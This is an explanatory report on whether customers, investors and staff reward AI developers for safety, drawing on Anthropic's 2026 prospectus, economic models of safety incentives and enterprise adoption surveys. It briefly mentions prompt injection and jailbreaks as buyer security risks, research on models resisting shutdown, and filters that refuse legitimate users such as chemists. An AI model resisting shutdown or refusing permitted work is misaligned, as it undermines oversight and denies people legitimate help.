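# Enterprise and consumer demand for reliable AI as a market reward for careful developers

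## What would it mean for the market to reward careful AI developers?

A market reward for careful AI development is extra profit a company earns because its buyers, lenders, insurers or staff prefer AI made with more caution. Some companies that build large AI models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots and coding tools, say they already earn this reward. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best-documented case, but it has an interest in customers and investors believing the claim.

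A careful developer is an AI company that accepts extra cost, delay or lost sales to make its models safer than its customers or the law require. Its safety premium is the extra revenue it earns because buyers think it is safer. Customers may pay for safety they don't require because they still prefer it. A bank may require every supplier to hold a security certificate, which earns a supplier nothing extra once all its rivals have one, and still choose the supplier it trusts most among those that qualify. Customers may also be paying for something else, such as a model that follows instructions, when the same engineering happens to make the model safer for everybody. Anthropic's version of the claim that the market rewards careful developers relies mostly on this overlap.

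The size of the reward matters because developers now use each model to help build the next. If customers paid a large and lasting premium for reliable AI, a careful developer could spend more on safety for each new model without falling behind its competitors.

### How developers earn money, and why they keep needing more

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by the token, a few characters of text, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, which describes the prospectus the company filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. The more a customer's software uses the model, the larger the bill. Developers also sell fixed-fee subscriptions and offer free or cheap consumer plans. OpenAI shows ads to ChatGPT users on its free plan and its lowest subscription tier. Consumer plans can also lead to business sales. In the prospectus, quoted in The New Republic's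 *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, Anthropic calls individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", meaning that people who like Claude at home then press for it at work.

A developer has to keep releasing competitive models to keep this income. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Kahn (2025) in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* that the company releases a new model every three to four months. Around the same time, OpenAI and Google overtook Claude on some coding tests, and Anthropic then retook most of the lead. A developer pays to train a model before earning anything from it, and computing power is Anthropic's largest expense. Much of that expense is fixed while revenue varies with use, and Anthropic's prospectus lists this mismatch as a risk, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A model that sells badly therefore doesn't earn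 enough to pay for its successor. Amodei has said that Anthropic would lose, and eventually cease to exist, if it held back while its rivals released new models.

CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* highlights a warning that models used to help build later models could pass on their own flaws, which people would struggle to find or fix in the new models. Carelessness with one model may therefore cause greater problems in the next.

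### What a buyer notices

Business buyers encounter predictability first. A model should answer the same request equally well tomorrow, and it should still work when a request is oddly worded. Because a model can be predictably wrong, buyers want reliability, which means predictably doing the correct thing across repeated and varied use. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that this is hard to achieve because models are statistical systems that developers grow more than build, and he treated how people use them as a separate problem. For corporate customers, reliability also covers the service around the model. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO* lists workflow continuity, compliance assurance and stable service levels.

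To a buyer, security means that company secrets stay inside the company and that outsiders cannot take over the model. An attacker might try a prompt injection, which is an instruction hidden in an email or web page that the model reads, or a jailbreak, which is wording that gets around the model's restrictions. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) defines a secure system as one with limited potential for misuse or subversion. Buyers have a much larger stake in preventing subversion, which hurts the firm that runs the model, than in preventing misuse, which mostly hurts others.

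An honest model does not invent facts, acknowledges gaps in its knowledge and tells users when their plans are bad. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, is one way a model can fail to be honest. Buyers can be satisfied with a sycophantic model even if its answers are poor, because a flattering answer may please them at first and cause harm later.

Buyers do not always have a reason to pay for preventing harm to third parties, people who are neither buyer nor seller. Sometimes the interests of buyers and third parties align. Askell and her co-authors use the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault. Drivers have a reason to pay for good brakes, and pedestrians benefit without paying. But when a court buys biased software to assess defendants before trial, the errors harm the accused, and the buyer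 has little reason of its own to pay for preventing them.

Catastrophe is even further from the buyer's experience. Customers can punish an ordinary failure by switching suppliers, but Askell and colleagues point out that this "wait and see" approach fails when the harm is irreversible. The blame would also spread beyond the company responsible. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a serious incident involving any frontier model, one at the leading edge of capability, could damage the whole industry's reputation.

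One safeguard (a refusal rule, filter, monitor or access limit that restricts what a released model will do) can serve several of these ends. Kahn writes that many business customers think it is harder to make Claude reveal company secrets, produce hate speech or explain how to build a bioweapon. A leak would harm the customer directly, and hate speech would embarrass it. A bioweapon would harm other people, so the customer's commercial interest in preventing one is mostly limited to avoiding the scandal of having supplied the chatbot. Research into whether a future model might resist being shut down changes almost nothing that today's buyers can see.

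### What care costs and how a reward could arrive

Some of the costs are direct expenses. Anthropic employs people to attack its own models and others to investigate suspicious users, and it removes certain papers on dangerous viruses from its training data. It also runs separate AI models, called classifiers, that check users' prompts and Claude's answers, which uses computing power that could have served customers or trained a better model.

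The cost of delay is harder to estimate. Askell and colleagues note that the first company to market can lock in users and secure scarce talent, data and hardware. But they concede that latecomers often do better, because they can copy the leader and learn from its mistakes, so how much a company loses by waiting depends on the market. Where new models come out every three to four months, a one-month delay takes up a quarter to a third of the time between releases. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns.

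Developers lose sales when they refuse requests or restrict access. A filter that blocks attackers will sometimes also block a paying chemist or security engineer, who may take the work to a rival. Releasing a model only to approved users shrinks its market, and declining to build a product, such as certain facial recognition systems, gives up all of its revenue. But care can also save money. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it might have to withdraw, retrain or modify released models "at significant expense" if it discovers dangerous abilities late, and more testing before release should make that rarer.

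The market could reward careful developers by letting them charge higher prices, attract more customers, or keep customers longer. Kahn found most businesses willing to pay more for slightly better accuracy on essential tasks, though he expected that willingness to fade as rival models converge, and accuracy is only one part of safety. Keeping customers longer is worth a good deal to Anthropic. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that five customers supplied roughly a quarter of its recent revenue and that many customers could cut their spending at any time.

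Other rewards would never show up in sales. Lenders and investors might accept a lower return from a company they think less likely to meet disaster, and insurers might charge it less. But carefulness could also put investors off. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) tells prospective shareholders that the company must balance their financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects. Its president, Daniela Amodei, said in 2023 that investors who care only about returns might do better elsewhere. A reward in hiring looks more promising. Kahn reports that Anthropic's mission helped it keep staff while Meta was reportedly offering experienced researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

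### Where the claim comes from

Economists and lawyers who study product safety have long held that a company will invest in safety if buyers can see how safe its products are and choose accordingly. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, applied this idea to AI in 2019. They argued that safer systems tend to have a higher market value, and that a company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years should take that value into account.

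Their paper nonetheless gives little support to the view that safety sells. They thought these incentives were weaker in AI than in other industries, because buyers cannot judge complex models and much of the harm falls on third parties. They warned that a company might never recoup the cost of responsible development through sales or avoided lawsuits. Competition could weaken the incentives further if one company cut safety work to move faster and its rivals, having fallen behind, cut theirs to catch up. They proposed cooperation between companies as a remedy.

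Anthropic's founders at first gave a different reason for needing revenue. In July 2023, Vox reported that the company believed safety research requires experiments on the most advanced models, which only well-funded firms can build. On this argument, Anthropic needs revenue to fund safety research, whether or not safety attracts customers.

Amodei made the stronger claim in Kahn's interview of December 2025, where he said that Anthropic had found "synergies" between its safety work and models that appeal to companies, and that "Businesses value trust and reliability." Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) gave a tidier version the next day, summarising him as arguing that enterprises want models that are easily controlled and understood, and that the same qualities are necessary to avoid disaster. The wording is Semafor's, and it combines two claims that need separate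 evidence. Businesses may well want controllable models, but a customer's satisfaction does not show that the same degree of control would prevent a catastrophe.

Kahn also offers a rival explanation for Anthropic's success in his article, where he says that Claude wins business largely because it outperforms competitors at tasks companies care about, above all coding. In a newsletter published the same day, *How Anthropic’s safety first approach won over big business*, Kahn (2025) called coding clearly one reason for the company's lead and the safety focus "part of the answer".

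By February 2026 Amodei sounded less comfortable. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, quotes him saying that under heavy commercial pressure he and his colleagues "make it even harder for ourselves because we have all this safety stuff". This and the earlier interview can both be true, since safety can attract customers and still cost more than they bring in. The prospectus does not settle whether it does. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) thinks the prospectus plays down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. That would be strange if investors pay extra for caution, but lawyers write prospectuses to make unusual companies sound normal.

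### The break-even condition

Whether care pays for itself is a matter of arithmetic once the quantities have names. Let R be yearly revenue and m the margin, the share of each extra dollar of sales that remains after the cost of serving the customer. Let C be the yearly cost of care, l the share of sales that care loses through delays and refusals, and g the extra sales that it attracts, as a share of R. Care breaks even through sales alone when

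g × m × R ≥ C + l × m × R, which simplifies to g ≥ C / (m × R) + l.

If the reward comes instead as a price rise p, nearly all of it is profit, because serving the customer costs no more than before. The condition becomes

p ≥ C / R + l × m.

Suppose a developer has revenue of $50bn a year and a margin of 40%. Being careful costs it $1bn a year and loses it 3% of its sales. Those lost sales are worth $1.5bn in revenue and $0.6bn in profit, so care costs $1.6bn a year in total. To earn that back at the same margin, the developer needs $4bn of new sales, or 8% of revenue. Alternatively, it could charge about 3.3% more on its remaining sales, assuming no buyers leave over the price. It could also combine the two, with 4% more sales and prices 1.6% higher. Savings elsewhere could help too. An interest rate 1.6 percentage points lower on $100bn of debt would cover the full $1.6bn, and 5,000 employees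 who each accepted $100,000 a year less than a rival offered would cover $0.5bn.

The answer moves a good deal with the assumptions, as these variations on the same invented company show.

| Change to the example | Extra sales needed | Or price rise needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 3.2% |
| Care costs $3bn a year | 18% | 7.2% |
| Care loses 10% of sales | 15% | 6% |
| Margin is 20% | 13% | 2.6% |
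| Revenue is $5bn | 53% | 21.2% |

The last row matters for new entrants because much of the cost of care does not shrink with the company. A premium that a large developer would hardly notice could therefore decide whether a small one survives. Growth helps a lineage only if revenue keeps pace with the cost of care. Suppose the invented company's revenue rises by half from one generation to the next, to $75bn, while its cost of care doubles to $2bn. The extra sales it needs then rise from 8% to 9.7%.

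The quantity g is the difference between what a careful developer sells and what the same developer would have sold without the care. Company accounts don't record it because nobody observes the second figure. If a company's revenue rises tenfold while it runs a large safety team, the team may have caused much of that growth, or none of it if customers bought the product for its coding ability.

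## How much safety does economic theory say buyers will pay for?

Without seeing any company's accounts, economists can work out which kinds of care should win sales. Much depends on who would suffer the harm and whether buyers can see what they are paying for.

### Harm to the buyer and harm to others

A self-interested buyer will pay for extra safety up to the value of the losses it prevents for that buyer, but will pay nothing to prevent losses to third parties, which economists call externalities.

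Suppose an employer uses AI to screen job applications, and a more careful version costs the developer an extra $12 per thousand applications to supply. It saves the employer $8 in bad hires and saves wrongly rejected applicants $30 in lost wages. The total gain is $38, but the employer will pay at most $8 extra, so the developer loses at least $4 per thousand applications by supplying the careful version instead of the standard one.

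Lawsuits, fines and bad publicity can shift some of the applicants' losses onto the employer. If the employer bears a share s of those losses, it will pay up to 8 + 30s dollars. This reaches $12 once s is about 13%, so a fairly weak threat would be enough in this example. The threat becomes less effective as the harm grows, because a company can't lose more than it owns. A firm worth $1bn that helps to cause a $100bn disaster can bear at most 1% of the damage.

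Buyers would be among the victims of a global catastrophe, but each buyer gains almost nothing by paying to prevent one, because a single payment barely changes the risk. Suppose a $1bn safety programme would lower everybody's risk of death by one in 100,000, and a customer values that reduction at $100. If the customer pays an extra $100, it funds a ten-millionth of the programme, and the customer's own benefit is worth a thousandth of a cent. Each customer does better by letting the others pay. Governments fund national defence through taxes for the same reason.

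### The market for lemons

A buyer who would benefit from careful AI still has to know which AI is careful. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using second-hand cars as an example. Sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that suits an average car. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, which lowers the average quality of the cars on sale, and buyers then offer even less.

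Suppose that buyers value careful AI at 110 and careless AI at 100, and that developers can charge the full value.

| | Careful AI | Careless AI |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the buyer | 110 | 100 |
| Cost to the developer | 96 | 90 |
| Profit if buyers can tell them apart | 14 | 10 |
| Profit if buyers pay 105 for either | 9 | 15 |

In a simple example, buyers value a careless developer's product at 100 and a careful developer's at 110, and care costs the developer 6. Care is profitable if buyers can tell the products apart. If they can't, and they think half of all developers are careful, they pay 105 for either product. A careless developer then earns 6 more than a careful one because it avoids the cost of care.

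If a share s of developers is careful, buyers will pay 100 + 10s. Careful AI costs 6 more to make, so careless developers keep an advantage of 6 whatever the price. As developers give up on care, s falls and the price falls with it, until the market has only careless AI at a price of 100, even though buyers would have paid 10 more for careful AI.

Akerlof's car owners cannot change the quality of their cars, so the good cars leave the market, but a developer can choose how careful to be, so it may stay in the market and stop being careful. A developer that stayed careful at a price of 100 would still earn 4 and survive, but each careless rival would have 10 to spend on its next model.

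Care can be profitable even if some buyers can't recognise it. If developers negotiate a price with each customer, and a share q of customers can recognise care, then care brings in 10q on average and costs 6, so it is profitable once q exceeds 60%. If care cost only 2, the threshold would be 20%. Independent certification could raise q if buyers trusted the certifier.

Competition reduces the reward even when every buyer is well informed. Suppose careless developers compete until they sell at their cost of 90, which leaves their buyers 10 better off. A careful developer has to offer at least as good a deal, so it can charge no more than 100 and earns 4 instead of 14. If a second careful developer enters the market and competes on price, buyers still get careful AI, but the 4 disappears and neither developer earns a safety premium.

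### Qualities that buyers cannot judge even after use

The buyer of a bad second-hand car finds out when it breaks down and can warn others about the dealer, but some goods are hard to judge even after use. Michael Darby and Edi Karni called these credence goods in 1973, because the buyer has to take the seller's word for their quality. In car repair, for example, a driver who pays for a new part may never learn whether the old one would have lasted another five years.

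AI safety includes qualities that buyers notice within days and qualities that they may never be able to judge.

| Part of safety | Who bears most of the harm | When a buyer can judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct work that is easy to check, such as code that must run | The buyer | Within days |
| Sound advice on matters that users can't check themselves | The buyer | Often never |
| Keeping company secrets | The buyer | Only if a leak surfaces and somebody traces it |
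| Resistance to prompt injection | The buyer and its customers | Only after testing or an attack |
| Refusing to help with weapons | Third parties | Almost never |
| Staying under human control as models become more capable | Everybody | Possibly only after a disaster |

The lower rows of the table are mostly credence goods. If nobody has built a bioweapon with a chatbot's help, the reason may be that its safeguards are excellent or that nobody competent has tried. Sycophancy belongs here too when a user asks for advice, because someone who follows flattering advice and does badly can't see how honest advice would have turned out.

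Buyers can learn very little about the risk of rare disasters from a clean record. Suppose a buyer thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that a careless developer has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, against 0.1% for a careful one. After five years without a disaster, the buyer should think there is a 51% chance that the developer is careful. In the lemons example, this would raise what the buyer would pay from 105 to about 105.1, while care still costs 6. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a record that long would cover many different models.

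Buyers can learn about frequent errors much more easily than about catastrophes. If one model gets 5% of coding tasks wrong and another gets 2% wrong, checking a few hundred tasks will usually show which is better. Buyers can also pay to learn more. A hospital could have doctors check a sample of AI-written summaries instead of taking the developer's word for their accuracy. Buyers have no comparable sample of catastrophes to check.

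### How much a company will pay to avoid its own accidents

When a failure does show up in a company's accounts, economists can calculate how much the company should spend to prevent it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single provider that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use chatbots to deal with customers. If a chatbot gave unqualified legal advice to a customer who asked about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation would suffer. In the main version of Tsoy's model, the provider bears none of this loss, so it cares about accidents only because they affect what the agencies will pay.

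The companies act in this order, and each looks ahead to what the others will do later:

1. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over a fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much extra safety training to do with its own data.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and compete for customers.

A firm's cost for each unit it produces is

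c = a + b / n^β.

Here n is the amount of safety data behind the firm's version of the model. It combines the firm's own data with the provider's, which counts for less because it is less specific to the firm's work. The term a is the cost that would remain after perfect training, including any accidents that no amount of data can prevent. The avoidable accident costs depend on b, and β determines how quickly they fall as n grows.

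Tsoy does not specify a value for β. If it is 0.5, a firm needs four times as much safety data to halve its avoidable accident costs, because the square root of four is two. With b = 20, 100 training examples leave avoidable accident costs of 2 per unit, 400 leave 1, and 1,600 leave 0.5. The first 300 extra examples save 1 per unit and the next 1,200 save 0.5, so each example in the second batch saves an eighth as much on average. If β were 0.25, halving the costs would take 16 times as much data.

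A firm stops adding data when one more example would cost more than it saves. In Tsoy's model this happens at

n = (βAb / λ)^(1/(1+β)),

where λ is the price of an example and A is the profit a firm loses when its cost per unit rises by one. With β at 0.5, doubling the cost of every accident leads the firm to use about 59% more safety data, which reduces its accident rate by about 21%. Firms in this model do respond to the cost of accidents, but they respond weakly.

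### Why firms may spend too much and the provider too little

A safer model lowers a firm's costs, which lets it win customers from its rivals. The firm counts all of that as a gain, although much of it is the rivals' loss, so competing firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. By Tsoy's formulas, five competing firms would each reach a safety level about 76% above the one that maximises their joint profit if their products are partial substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), β is 0.5, and the firms do some of the safety training themselves.

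But profit leaves out the benefit to customers of lower prices and larger output. With that benefit included, the same five firms invest about 5% too little, and ten such firms would invest about 4% too much. A firm with more rivals has less business to protect, so going from five firms to ten lowers each firm's safety level by about a quarter, unless the provider does enough safety training to make up for it.

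In Tsoy's model, the provider can charge a higher fee, the safety premium, for a safer AI system. But it has already paid for the safety training when bargaining starts, and each firm agrees to pay only part of what the improvement is worth to it.

Suppose ten firms in separate markets each gain $1m from a safety programme that costs the provider $6m. If provider and firm have equal bargaining power, the provider gets half of each gain, or $5m in total. It therefore turns down a programme worth $10m to the firms. The firms would be better off if they jointly paid the provider to go ahead, but each negotiates alone. With 13 firms, the provider would collect $6.5m and run the programme. A provider with many customers has more reason to invest, because one round of safety training benefits all of them.

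How a provider charges also affects how much it invests in safety. A charge per token makes each extra use more expensive, so firms use the model less and the provider gains less from improving it. Tsoy finds that the provider earns more, and invests more in safety, when it charges a flat fee and supplies the computing at cost. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from charges per token, which in Tsoy's analysis give a provider less incentive to invest in safety.

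Tsoy also sketches a market with several providers. If switching between them is costly for firms, competition lowers the fees but doesn't change the amount of safety investment. That would help buyers but discourage a developer that hopes to fund its next model from a safety premium. The result also assumes that the providers aren't in a race. Wioletta Dziuda and her co-authors model such a race, in which the first company to build artificial general intelligence wins an enormous reward. According to the University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy, where Dziuda teaches, they find that each company devotes a smaller share of its resources to safety as more companies enter.

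### What Tsoy's model leaves out

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk and covers only smaller errors that become predictably rarer as training data grows. The model is therefore good evidence that businesses have a reason to pay for fewer chatbot errors, but no evidence that they would pay to prevent a disaster. It also assumes that safety data never makes a model less useful, so it leaves out the sales a developer loses when its safeguards refuse a customer's request.

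Tsoy's main model leaves out direct harm to consumers from accidents. An appendix adds this harm, and Tsoy finds that it doesn't always raise the ideal level of safety spending. Safer AI is cheaper for firms to use, so they use more of it, which leads to more of the accidents that training can't prevent. If those accidents cause most of the harm, safety spending can increase total harm, because the extra use causes more harm than the safer product prevents.

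In another appendix, the provider is liable for accidents. If the law only moves some of the existing liability from the firms to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match, and neither safety nor anybody's profit changes. If the law creates new liability, accidents become more expensive, so both sides have more reason to prevent them. But the business also becomes less profitable, so they invest less. Safety improves if training can prevent most of these accidents, and may get worse if it can't. Other models address who ought to be liable.

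### How a weak safety rule can backfire

If buyers won't pay for enough safety, a government could require a minimum. A weak minimum can make AI less safe, as Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari showed in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025). In their model, a general AI developer first chooses how much to invest in safety and performance. A specialist then adapts the AI for a field such as healthcare, adding to its safety and performance, and the two companies share the revenue.

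In the simplest case, the two companies split the revenue equally, and each unit of safety adds one unit of revenue. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.5.

Now suppose a regulator bars the specialist from selling anything with a safety level below 0.4, when the current level is 0.5. The developer can stop investing in safety, because the specialist will have to supply all 0.4 itself. The developer saves 0.0625 in costs and loses only 0.05 in revenue. The specialist earns less than before but more than it would by leaving the market, so it complies, and the product's safety falls to 0.4. An account in Fast Company Middle East explains that the developer can cut its investment by more than the downstream company adds. In this example, the developer cuts 0.25 and the specialist adds 0.15.

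The same rule would change nothing in Tsoy's model, because the downstream company there responds differently to a less safe AI model. Without regulation, Laufer and colleagues' specialist adds 0.25 to the product's safety whatever it receives. If the developer cut its contribution to zero, the product would be only half as safe and the developer would lose 0.125 in revenue, so it keeps investing. The rule removes the threat of that loss by forcing the specialist to make up the shortfall. Tsoy's firms make up the shortfall anyway, because they add data until they reach the level that suits them, so a legal minimum below that level has no effect.

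This difference comes from different assumptions about what extra safety is worth. In Tsoy's formula, each example prevents fewer accidents than the one before, so a firm that receives a less safe model has more to gain from improving it. Laufer and colleagues assume that every unit of safety earns the same revenue and a company's costs depend only on the safety it adds itself, so the specialist has no reason to do more when the developer does less.

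Tsoy attributes the disagreement to Laufer and colleagues' cost assumptions and to their not modelling downstream competition and bargaining directly. Bargaining can't be the whole explanation, because Laufer and colleagues still found backfiring when they let the companies negotiate how to share the revenue.

Either assumption could fit a real company. A bank that tests until the remaining risk is acceptable behaves like Tsoy's firms, and a start-up that runs the same short checklist on every model behaves like Laufer and colleagues' specialist. The backfiring result may also apply to private demand. If a large customer sets a safety minimum for the company that sells it an application, but not for the developer of the underlying model, it could give the developer the same opportunity to cut back. Laufer and colleagues find that suitable minimums for both companies can raise safety and leave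 both better off, since each can invest knowing that the other must too.

### A premium for proven safety

Buyers who can't inspect an AI system may prefer one that others have already used without trouble. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) assume a preference of this sort in *AI Safety and Competition*, rather than deriving it from what consumers want. In their model, two companies each decide whether to release an AI system now or to test it privately and release it later. If both release at the same time, they split the market equally. If only one releases early and its system proves safe, it keeps more than half of the market when the other arrives. Choi and colleagues attribute this advantage mainly to being first, for example through data from early users, but they say it can also represent a premium for a safe technology.

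In this model, a larger premium for releasing first makes companies more likely to release too early. Suppose the whole market is worth 100, private testing is perfectly accurate, and there is a 30% chance that both companies' systems are safe. A company that releases alone before testing is done takes an expected loss of 8. If it would keep 60% of the market against a safe rival, it would gain 10 over an equal split, which is an expected gain of 3 given the 30% chance that both systems are safe. This is less than the loss of 8, so both companies prefer to wait. If it would keep 90%, the expected gain is 12, and both release early.

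The premium has this effect because a company can earn it only by releasing its system and avoiding disaster. Private testing would reveal the same faults without exposing the public to them, but in this model it attracts no extra customers.

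## Do companies that buy AI spend more with developers they consider safe?

Economic theory suggests that businesses will pay for safety when it protects them and they can see it. Anthropic's revenue rose from $41m in 2023 to $4.59bn in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, and then reached $16.29bn in the first half of 2026. This growth is not strong evidence that businesses pay for safety, because they could have chosen Claude for many reasons. When buyers explain their choices, they mostly talk about what the models can do, especially in coding.

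### Which developers businesses pay

Ramp, an American company that provides corporate cards and bill payment, publishes a monthly index of its customers' AI purchases. Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that in October 2026, 44.8% of these businesses paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI, and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Anthropic first overtook OpenAI in Ramp's data in April, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

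Ramp's index measures revealed preference, which is what buyers choose rather than what they say they want. But it covers only firms on Ramp's platform. Marshall (2026) notes in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* that this leaves out large enterprises that use other payment providers. The index also misses free tools and employees' personal accounts, and it counts each firm once, whether it spends $20 or $20m.

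Counting firms this way can mislead because spending is so uneven that a developer could have more customers than its rival and still earn less. Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue that goes to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that most of these businesses are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. The typical firm in this top 1% spends $10,200 per employee per month on AI, while the median firm spends $16.32.

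Many of these customers pay both Anthropic and OpenAI. In October, 56.8% of firms on Ramp paid for AI, but the shares paying Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% of firms paid both. That is at least 64% of Anthropic's customers on Ramp. A firm that pays both hasn't rejected either as unsafe, though it might send its most sensitive work to the one it trusts more.

OpenAI was well ahead, however, in a survey of large companies by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. The firm surveyed 100 senior executives at Global 2000 companies, which are among the world's largest listed firms. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports that 78% of these companies used OpenAI's models in real work and 44% used Anthropic's, and that OpenAI received about 56% of their spending on models. Anthropic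 had gained more ground since May 2025 than any other leading developer.

Andreessen Horowitz did not choose its respondents at random and warns that they may be more advanced in AI than other companies. Even a random sample of 100 would give the 44% figure a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The survey also excluded start-ups that sell AI coding tools, which probably lowered Anthropic's share. Still, Wang and colleagues cite a separate panel of about 1,000 companies, run by the data firm Yipit, in which the gap between the two developers was similar.

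In August 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat asked companies which agent platform they mainly build on. An agent platform is software that coordinates AI agents as they carry out multi-step tasks. Of the 162 organisations that named one, 33% chose OpenAI's, 24% Google's and 11% Anthropic's. Among companies that used OpenAI's platform at all, 69% made it their main one, compared with 38% of those that used Anthropic's.

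Marshall rightly calls these figures a snapshot. Respondents volunteered, and they leaned towards mid-sized companies outside technology. Microsoft led the survey in April and May, Anthropic in June, Microsoft again in July and OpenAI in August. Companies don't rebuild their software every month, so changes in who answered probably explain most of these swings.

| Source | Who it covers | Anthropic | OpenAI | Main weakness |
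|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kharazian, October 2026 | US businesses on Ramp | 44.8% pay it | 40.6% pay it | Misses many large companies and counts firms, not dollars |
| Wang and colleagues, January 2026 | 100 executives at Global 2000 companies | 44% use it in real work | 78% use it in real work | Non-random sample, run by an OpenAI investor |
| Yipit, cited by Wang and colleagues | About 1,000 mid-sized and large companies | About 55% use it | About 85% use it | Private panel |
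| Marshall, August 2026 | 162 organisations with at least 100 employees | 11% mainly build on it | 33% mainly build on it | Self-selected, and the leader changes between surveys |

Anthropic leads only in Ramp's figures and does worse among large established firms. This suggests that companies aren't choosing it mainly for its caution, since large firms have the most to lose from a leak or a scandal. The comparison is rough, because the survey of large companies is nine months older than the Ramp figures and many of those companies adopted OpenAI's models early and kept them. By September 2026, more than 30% of Global 2000 companies were each bringing Anthropic at least $100,000 a year.

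### What Anthropic tells investors about its customers

In its prospectus, Anthropic gives its own account of why businesses choose Claude. It says it builds Claude to follow written rules about safety and honesty (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). It also says its coding agent, Claude Code, changed the market's idea of what AI can do, and that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Claude Opus 5. Customers can check that saving against their bills, but would find it much harder to work out how much of their spending depends on Claude's written rules.

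On the filing's cover, Anthropic cites its commitment to AI safety to explain its unusual legal structure, under which a trust with no financial stake will generally choose most of the directors. This describes how the company is run, but it is not evidence that customers pay more for safety. The prospectus is also a sales document, for an offering of about 956 million shares at $83 each, or about $79bn (Anthropic, 2026, *Anthropic prices initial public offering*). Securities law gives the company good reason to report its revenue accurately, but a statement about why customers like a product is much harder to disprove.

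Anthropic says that metered sales, such as those by the token, will remain "the substantial majority" of its revenue, but it doesn't give a percentage. Before the filing, an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* estimated that roughly 80% of revenue came from businesses. Businesses also buy subscriptions, so that figure doesn't measure the share from metered sales.

Because Anthropic charges by usage, its revenue is a poor guide to how many buyers value safety. A software company whose agents write code all day might spend thousands of times as much as a law firm that chose Claude because the firm trusts it. Rijo reports that Claude Enterprise users who don't write code bring in less than $75 a month on average. If Anthropic's caution appeals mostly to these users, it could win the company many customers while adding little to its revenue.

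Five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's roughly $33bn revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of about $1.7bn each. None supplied more than 10% of the total, whereas the two largest customers supplied 12% each in 2025, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*.

Anthropic does not name these customers. The New Republic says the two largest are widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, which both sell their own AI products. Companies like these can test models thoroughly before they buy, so they may judge reliability better than most buyers. Their reasons for choosing Claude affect Anthropic's revenue more than the reasons of thousands of small firms do, but a general survey of buyers is unlikely to reveal what those large customers' reasons are.

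The number of customers each bringing in at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to more than 11,900 in the year to September 2026. More than 1,900 of these brought in at least $1m, and about 250 brought in at least $10m.

### The reasons buyers give

The executives Wang and colleagues surveyed mostly attributed Anthropic's gains to its models' abilities. Anthropic led in software development and data analysis, where the executives cited rapid improvements since the second half of 2024. Its progress in writing and reasoning also impressed them. Three-quarters of Anthropic's customers in the survey were using one of its two newest models in real work, while many of OpenAI's customers still used older models that "work well enough".

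Companies in the same survey also cited trust, but it often benefited suppliers other than Anthropic. When they could, 65% preferred to buy AI from established suppliers, citing trust, easier integration with existing systems and simpler purchasing. Microsoft, which already sells software to most large companies, led in both office chat and coding tools. This kind of trust depends more on a long business relationship than on how carefully a developer trained its model.

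Companies have also come to trust AI developers more in general. About 80% were comfortable getting models directly from a developer instead of through a cloud company, up from about 40% in March 2024. More than a third preferred closed models, which developers keep on their own systems, to open ones that anyone can download, partly because of data security. This helps OpenAI and Google as much as Anthropic. Once buyers trust all three with their data, security is a requirement for winning their business but doesn't earn any of the three a safety premium over the others.

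Some buyers trust a model more because it is more capable. In the survey, 54% said that reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, had sped up their use of AI. One reason they gave was that they trusted these models more, because the models were more accurate and gave better explanations. A developer that improves its model's reasoning could win these customers without spending more on safety.

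Buyers also worry about depending on one supplier. When VentureBeat asked about letting a model developer control a company's agents, the most common concern was inflexibility across models and tools, at 28%, while 16% chose being locked in to one vendor. ITPro reports that in a poll of 500 US executives by the software company Zapier, 47% said their business would stop working properly if its main AI supplier shut off its service.

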